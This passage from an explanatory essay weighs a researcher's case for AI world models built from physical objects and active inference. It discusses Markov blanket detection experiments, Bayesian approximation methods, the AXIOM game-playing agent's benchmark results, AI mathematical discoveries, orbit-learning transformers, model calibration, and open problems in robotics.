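The zeros stop the object and its environment from affecting each other directly. The algorithm estimates the labels from the large-scale variables, then the variables from the labels, and repeats this before updating the matrix and other parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards a good fit and penalises needless complexity. They note that unrolling the loop into a neural network gives a variation on the transformer, so Beck's approach may be closer to large trained networks than his complaints suggest.

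They tried it on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and knocks one out at the far end. An older method, which assumes a fixed boundary, always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm's two most common answers both match ways that people see the toy. The most common labelled whichever balls were moving as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision. The second made the still balls a boundary between a left-hand group and a right-hand group.

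The second simulation, a burning fuse, goes back to Beck's early work on solid flames. The algorithm received data from 200 simulated burns, with fuel, oxidiser and temperature recorded at 200 points along the fuse. It labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. Oddly, the environment's variable tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own variable, which mostly tracked the heat released. Some runs of the algorithm settled on lower-scoring answers, such as treating the burned part of the fuse as the object.

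The Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose path circles one region and then another, has no separate objects. The algorithm labelled one region the object, the other the environment, and the crossing between them the boundary. In the last simulation, particles organised themselves into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, an early and a late membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

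These are good results for an algorithm that nobody told what to look for. But it counts the cell's membrane as two objects because the membrane changed, and a robot would usually do better to treat it as one object that can change. The tests are also small, and they are judged mainly by whether the labels look sensible to a person.

Beck and Ramstead report a more serious limit: the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It assumes linear dynamics, so it treats any more complicated behaviour as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon approach equal probability. A robot can't use such a model to plan by simulating the future. They planned to fix this by letting the system switch between several sets of linear rules. By the end of 2025, Beck was also trying the approach on simulated swimmers that crumple when they hit an obstacle and then recover their shape. He said the approach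 "more or less" captured how the swimmers lose and regain their identity.

### Why physics and not words

Beck says every model is grounded in something, even if only in its training data, so the useful question is what to ground it in. He thinks developers chose language largely because they wanted models they could talk to. Ramstead and colleagues call these "word models" and argue that language is a poor record of the world and of human thought. Most animals live without language, and scientists had to invent mathematics to describe nature precisely.

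Their positive argument comes from the free energy principle. They say that anything that survives must in some sense model its surroundings. A cell models the chemistry around it, and a mammal models a world of solid things that fall, roll and collide. People build more abstract thoughts out of these physical ones, which is why a teacher might explain curved space-time with a heavy ball on a rubber sheet. The argument works better as a hypothesis about people than as a proof. An animal must respond well to falling rocks to survive, but that doesn't establish how its brain must represent them.

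A model can be grounded in physics without modelling atoms. Beck counts a group of particles as an object when a few large-scale variables predict its behaviour so well that the details don't matter. A volume of gas qualifies because temperature, pressure and density are enough to predict its effect on its surroundings. Some of the best variables aren't visible. Predicting where a ball in flight will go next requires its momentum as well as its position, and a photograph doesn't show momentum. Beck says physicists chose momentum because it makes prediction simple, and he is agnostic about whether the universe really works that way.

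The case against basing AI on language is stronger than the case for building in objects, and developers can accept one without the other. *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025), a blog reply to the white paper, calls its criticisms of language models "somewhat fair" but questions the remedy. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, a 2026 conference paper from NeuroAI Lab, describes an alternative, a single model trained on raw video. Without further training for these tasks, the model can pick out objects, identify their moving parts and work out which objects are supporting others. The paper attributes these abilities to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of its data, as language models do. So a network can learn about objects from video without anyone building them in. It's unclear whether it can learn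 about them well enough to invent an aeroplane, which Beck's small models haven't done either.

### Optimising what happens inside

Beck's design needs a way to work out the state of each object as well as the rules it follows. He explains this through energy-based models, in which low energy means a good fit. Training an ordinary network adjusts only the weights $W$. An energy-based model also has internal states $h$, with a cost of their own:

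$$\min_W\sum_i L\big(y_i,f_W(x_i)\big)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\min_W\sum_i\min_{h_i}\Big[L\big(y_i,f_W(x_i,h_i)\big)+E(h_i)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error and $E$ is a penalty on the internal state. A Bayesian would read $E$ as a prior, because it penalizes some explanations more than others before any data arrive.

Beck's standard example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Training penalizes the network for inaccurate copies and for codes whose distribution is too far from a bell curve. A VAE doesn't quite fit his description, because it learns to estimate a good code in one step instead of searching for the best one each time.

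Beck sees test-time training, in which a network adjusts some of its weights for each new input, as a step toward his approach. It bothers him that developers often introduce this only at the end of training, after the network has learned to work with fixed weights. He thinks the network should be trained with these adjustments throughout, though he says he isn't an expert on the method.

Beck also likes JEPA, an architecture promoted by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It compresses both the input and the thing to be predicted, then predicts the second compressed version from the first. A system can then predict where a cat is going without predicting the exact pixels of the carpet. But it could also score perfectly by compressing everything to zero, so designers need extra techniques to prevent that.

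### Making Bayesian inference affordable

An energy-based model gives you the best explanation, but not how confident to be in it. Beck's remedy is the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the energy curves around its lowest point. For the bird calling from a bush, the energy of a direction $\theta$ is

$$E(\theta)=\frac{(\theta-10)^2}{2\times2^2}+\frac{(\theta-16)^2}{2\times4^2}$$

The lowest point is at 11.2 degrees. The curvature there is $1/4+1/16=0.3125$, and one divided by this is 3.2, the same variance that Bayes' rule gave. The match is exact because both cues are bell curves. If the bird were equally likely to be in either of two bushes, the method would account for only one of them.

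Natural gradients speed up learning. An ordinary training step makes a small change to the parameters, but a change of the same size can barely affect one model's predictions and transform another's. A natural-gradient step accounts for how much the probabilities will change, and in some models it can reach the exact posterior in one step. Suppose a robot starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at gripping eggs, then succeeds on 7 of 10 attempts. A full step takes it to the exact posterior, with counts of 8 successes and 4 failures. A half step takes it to 4.5 and 2.5, which is more cautious if the ten attempts are only a small sample of the data. The blanket-detection algorithm typically uses half steps.

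Beck's current favourite is the normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one and can run backwards. If $x=f(u)$ and $u$ follows a bell curve, then

$$p_x(x)=p_u\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last factor corrects for stretching. If $f$ doubles every number, it spreads the same probability over twice the distance, which halves the density. A flow could turn a camera image into variables that are easy to reason about and still give the probability of the original image. Beck thinks diffusion models, which power many image generators, are normalising flows with a particular training method.

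Beck says he would still use deep learning tools wherever they suit the job, and he routinely runs VAEs on new brain recordings. He also wants networks with the symmetries of the physical world built in, so that a robot that has learned about a cup doesn't have to learn about it again when somebody moves it across the table or turns it round. Turning it upside down is different because of gravity. In his plan, deep networks would turn messy pixel data into usable variables, which the object models would then work with. The four blanket-detection tests skipped that first step and used clean measurements from simulations, so they don't show whether the algorithm could find a cat in the output of a real camera.

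## Does the evidence so far support Beck?

In the December 2025 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck acknowledges that very little active-inference work is at scale, and that most of it uses "relatively small toy grid world type models". He blames this partly on evangelism, saying that researchers spent some twenty years showing that the framework could describe something in almost every field, and never focused on one really hard problem. He says they also wanted to be as Bayesian as possible, so they avoided the approximations that would have let them build bigger models.

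Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference has brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning, and that attempts to apply it have largely rediscovered familiar ways to encourage exploration. They combine it with a kind of reinforcement learning that predicts the whole spread of future rewards instead of the average, and report substantial gains on control tasks. But their method doesn't learn an explicit model of how the world changes, which is the part Beck cares about most.

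In October, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) noted in *JAXbounce* that earlier active-inference agents had played Pong-like games on grids as small as 5 by 6. Their new benchmark uses 15 continuous numbers to describe a ball and a bat, and the agent has to catch one falling ball. The agent that works from images relies on a pretrained neural network to turn each image into four numbers. The benchmark is a real advance on grid games, but the task is still far simpler than working in a warehouse.

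### An agent that expects to find objects

AXIOM, an agent that learns simple video games, is one of the best tests of anything like Beck's design. Researchers at the company VERSES describe it in *AXIOM* (2025). Beck isn't an author, but they thank him for discussions about the architecture and cite two of his papers, including the one on Markov blankets.

AXIOM groups raw pixels into objects by colour and position, and gives each object a type based on its colour and shape. It also builds up a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all the objects share, and learns what makes an object switch from one motion to another.

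It adds new categories in much the same way as the naturalist with the oversized beetle. An observation $y$ gets a new category if its log probability under the best existing one is below

$$\log p_0(y)+\log\alpha$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under an empty category and $\alpha$ sets how readily the agent adds more. If $\log p_0(y)=-4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is $-6.3$, so an observation that scores $-9$ gets a new category. Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to merge similar categories. This is how it can learn from a few missed balls that a ball reaching the bottom of the screen anywhere costs a point.

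The developers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement-learning agents: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game. The table gives the mean total reward (higher is better) and includes a version of AXIOM without the information-gain term.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
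|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM's mean score is higher than both BBF's and DreamerV3's on six games, level with the better of the two on two games, and the lowest of the three on Cross and Drive, although its developers say it matches or beats both rivals on every game. Its leads on Gold and Hunt are very large. After 100,000 steps of Hunt, BBF had reached about the score that AXIOM reached in 10,000, and DreamerV3 had made no measurable progress. AXIOM is also smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.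 But with the planning settings used for these results, AXIOM takes about 550 milliseconds per step to learn and plan, while BBF takes about 135.

This is good evidence that an agent built to look for objects needs less experience in a world made of objects. But VERSES designed the games as well as the agent, and filled them with single-coloured shapes that rarely interact. The developers also admit they engineered AXIOM's basic assumptions by hand.

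The evidence for active inference itself is much weaker. AXIOM scores a plan by adding its total predicted reward to 0.1 times its information gain. Without the information-gain term, it is an ordinary reward maximiser with a Bayesian world model, and that version scored higher on average in eight of the ten games. Several of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The information-gain term led the agent to repeat collisions because it could still learn from them, which is a mild version of Beck's worry about kicking the beach ball.

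In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the agent without curiosity did best by giving up after a few collisions. That would be a bad strategy if the reward for crossing were large enough. The developers expect information gain to matter more in games that are harder to explore.

### Is Bayesian inference affordable now?

*Gradient-free variational learning with conditional mixture networks* (Heins, Markovic and colleagues, 2024), on which Beck is a senior author, tests his claim that approximate Bayesian inference has become practical. Its network has two layers. The first chooses among 10 or 20 linear formulas for each input, and the second turns the result into a label. The method updates one part of the posterior at a time with a closed-form rule, holding the other parts fixed, instead of following gradients.

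Heins and colleagues trained the same network in three other ways. One was ordinary maximum likelihood, which uses backpropagation and gives a single best value for each weight. The other two were established Bayesian methods: NUTS, a slow but accurate sampler, and BBVI, a faster gradient-based approximation. The researchers scored each method on seven standard datasets by estimating how well it would predict new cases. The new method beat BBVI on five datasets and NUTS on two, and took far less time than either.

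It also beat maximum likelihood on all seven, but something looks wrong with that comparison. Maximum likelihood scored exactly −0.3133 on data about breast cancer, banknotes and sonar, three unrelated problems with two classes each. That number is $\ln\frac{e}{e+1}$, the score a perfectly confident correct answer gets if its probabilities of 1 and 0 are put through the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The scores for irises (three classes, −0.5514) and vehicles (four classes, −0.7437) match $\ln\frac{e}{e+2}$ and $\ln\frac{e}{e+3}$. Most likely the network's probabilities went through the softmax twice, which would have capped its scores at these values. The Bayesian methods' scores show no such pattern, so the comparison among them may well be sound.

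The tests were also tiny. The hidden layer had one fewer dimension than the number of classes, so for a two-class problem it held a single number. Running time rose steeply as the researchers enlarged that layer. They suggest several remedies, such as treating the hidden dimensions as independent, but each loses some detail in the posterior.

### A world model that also maximises reward

DreamerV3 both models the world and maximises reward, two approaches that Beck tends to contrast. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* that it learns a compact model of what its possible actions would lead to, then improves its behaviour by practising on imagined sequences. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) describes how such models generally work. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, a recurrent state carries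 information forward from earlier steps, and a dynamics model samples what the next code might be. The agent can repeat this sampling many times without acting in the real world.

Oh also points out that you can keep the world model and change the reward when the task changes. Beck hopes for the same benefit from his library of objects, so he needs to show that his models transfer better than learned codes.

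Part of the disagreement is about the word "explicit". For Oh, a world model is explicit if it has a separate function that predicts how the world changes, and DreamerV3 has one. Beck also wants the model to identify objects and their interactions, which DreamerV3's codes don't have to do. AXIOM's results favour modelling objects when the games are simple and experience is limited. In complicated worlds, deep learning is well ahead. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. AXIOM's developers list Minecraft as future work.

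### Can a predictor invent anything?

Beck doubts that prediction alone can do more than rework old solutions. In the December 2025 interview, he says the AI companies had begun to realise that function approximation wouldn't be enough. Evidence from the next year counted against the broad version of this claim.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. It is unclear how much of the idea was new, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that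 work.

The invariant subspace problem is a better test. The question is roughly whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model proved in December that the answer is no, by building a transformation that doesn't. This is quite like Beck's aeroplane, because the model had to assemble an object nobody had seen from parts that mathematicians understood. If joining a wing to a jet engine counts as invention, this construction should too.

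The mathematics doesn't refute Beck's narrower claim, which is about a "purely predictive model". Current language models start out that way, but developers then train them by reinforcement too. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This favours steps that work over steps that merely resemble what a mathematician would write next. So even if Beck is right about prediction alone, he could be wrong about the systems people now use.

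The evidence from mathematics also doesn't settle whether Beck is right about physical invention. A proof checker can reject thousands of bad ideas with almost no effort, but nobody can build and test thousands of aeroplane designs. A good model of wings and engines is much more useful when trials are expensive.

### Learning orbits without learning gravity

Beck allows that a large network's implicit picture of the world can be "more or less correct", but experiments on planetary orbits suggest that he may be conceding too much. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 20 billion tokens of planetary motion. It predicted orbits very accurately, but they found no sign of gravitational force in its internal representations. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) starts from this negative result.

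Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so at first the codes did not show which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear reading of the codes recovered positions only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represented positions this poorly had little chance of learning the law.

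Reducing the shortfall in $R^2$ with more data alone took a lot of data. In smaller experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins made the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cut it by a little over half. At larger sizes, extra data helped less.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the network actual coordinates, and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the planet's whole past path, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, as in Newton's theory. This makes sense because Newton's laws need only the last two positions and the acceleration $a$:

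$$x_{\text{next}}\approx 2x_{\text{now}}-x_{\text{before}}+a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

In this example, the orbit is a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If $x$ goes from 1 to 0.98 in one step, the acceleration along $x$ is $-0.98$, and the formula gives $1.96-1-0.039=0.921$ for the next $x$, which is correct to three decimal places.

The ellipse gives equally good predictions as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a second large planet passed nearby, the old ellipse would be wrong, whereas a model of forces could add the new pull. This supports Beck's view that good predictions can hide a model that is no use for anything new. But Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the inputs and shortening the memory of an ordinary transformer. They didn't have to give it a library of objects. (They did know in advance that physics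 is local in time, and a designer working on a less familiar problem might not know which restriction to choose.)

### Knowing what it doesn't know

Beck wants a machine to recognize the limits of its knowledge, and language models vary in how well they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer on questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

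The first two figures support Beck's complaint, but the last shows that a large trained network can usually decline to answer when it doesn't know. The rate should be read alongside accuracy, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. The rate also depends on what training rewarded. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one carries no penalty, a model that is 10% sure should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A model that guesses might therefore still estimate its own uncertainty well.

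Beck's robot, by contrast, has to notice unfamiliar objects. AXIOM's developers tested something close to this by changing the colour of everything halfway through each game. AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score dropped before it recovered. The developers could prevent this in some games by making AXIOM ignore colour, but not in Fruits, where the fruit and the dangerous rocks have the same shape. The change had no apparent effect on BBF, perhaps because it hadn't yet learned much. AXIOM detected the change but failed to identify it as irrelevant to how the objects behaved. A warehouse robot with the same weakness would have to relearn how a forklift behaves after it was repainted.

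### Robots, and learning on the job

Beck's case is strongest in robotics. In July 2026, Liang and colleagues listed calibrated uncertainty, recovery from mistakes and reasoning about contact among the open problems. Many robot policies produce the next movement without any usable record of its expected effect. A robot whose policy works for half-empty jugs might drop a full one, and nobody could tell from the policy which assumption had failed. Such policies also depend on the robot's body, so fitting a different gripper can mean retraining.

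They want a robot's model to predict the consequences of an action and to indicate how far ahead the prediction reaches, how uncertain it is and when it applies. Beck would presumably agree with all of that, and they see much the same problem as he does, but they don't settle on his solution. They leave open whether the prediction should be a video, a geometric description or a compressed code, and they allow for training the whole system end to end.

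*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues for active inference in robots because one objective could cover perception, control and learning, which engineers usually handle with separate modules. That design would be neater, but AXIOM's results give some reason to doubt that it would work better, at least where exploring means colliding with things.

Beck thinks robots trained in simulators do poorly in the real world mainly because the simulated physics is inaccurate and the robots' internal models aren't structured like the world. Better physics should help almost any robot that trains in a simulator, including one that runs on a single large network. To support Beck's second explanation, researchers would have to train a single-network robot and one with object models in the same simulator, and find that the one with object models works better in the real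 world.

On continual learning, Beck points out that even the visual system loses fidelity if it goes without input for years. Liang and colleagues propose a more cautious plan than his. Robots would record what they did and what happened, and evaluators would decide which records were reliable enough to use in further training. This is slower than revising the model of a vase as soon as a bowling ball hits it, but it gives evaluators a chance to catch unreliable records, such as those made with a dirty camera lens.

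AXIOM learns from each frame as it arrives and doesn't need to store old frames for retraining. But it never revises a motion it has learned and can only add new ones. BBF and DreamerV3 also kept learning throughout the games, so a deep network doesn't have to stop learning once it is deployed. Ten thousand steps of a simple game are too few to show which kind of agent would keep its old skills over months in a real warehouse.
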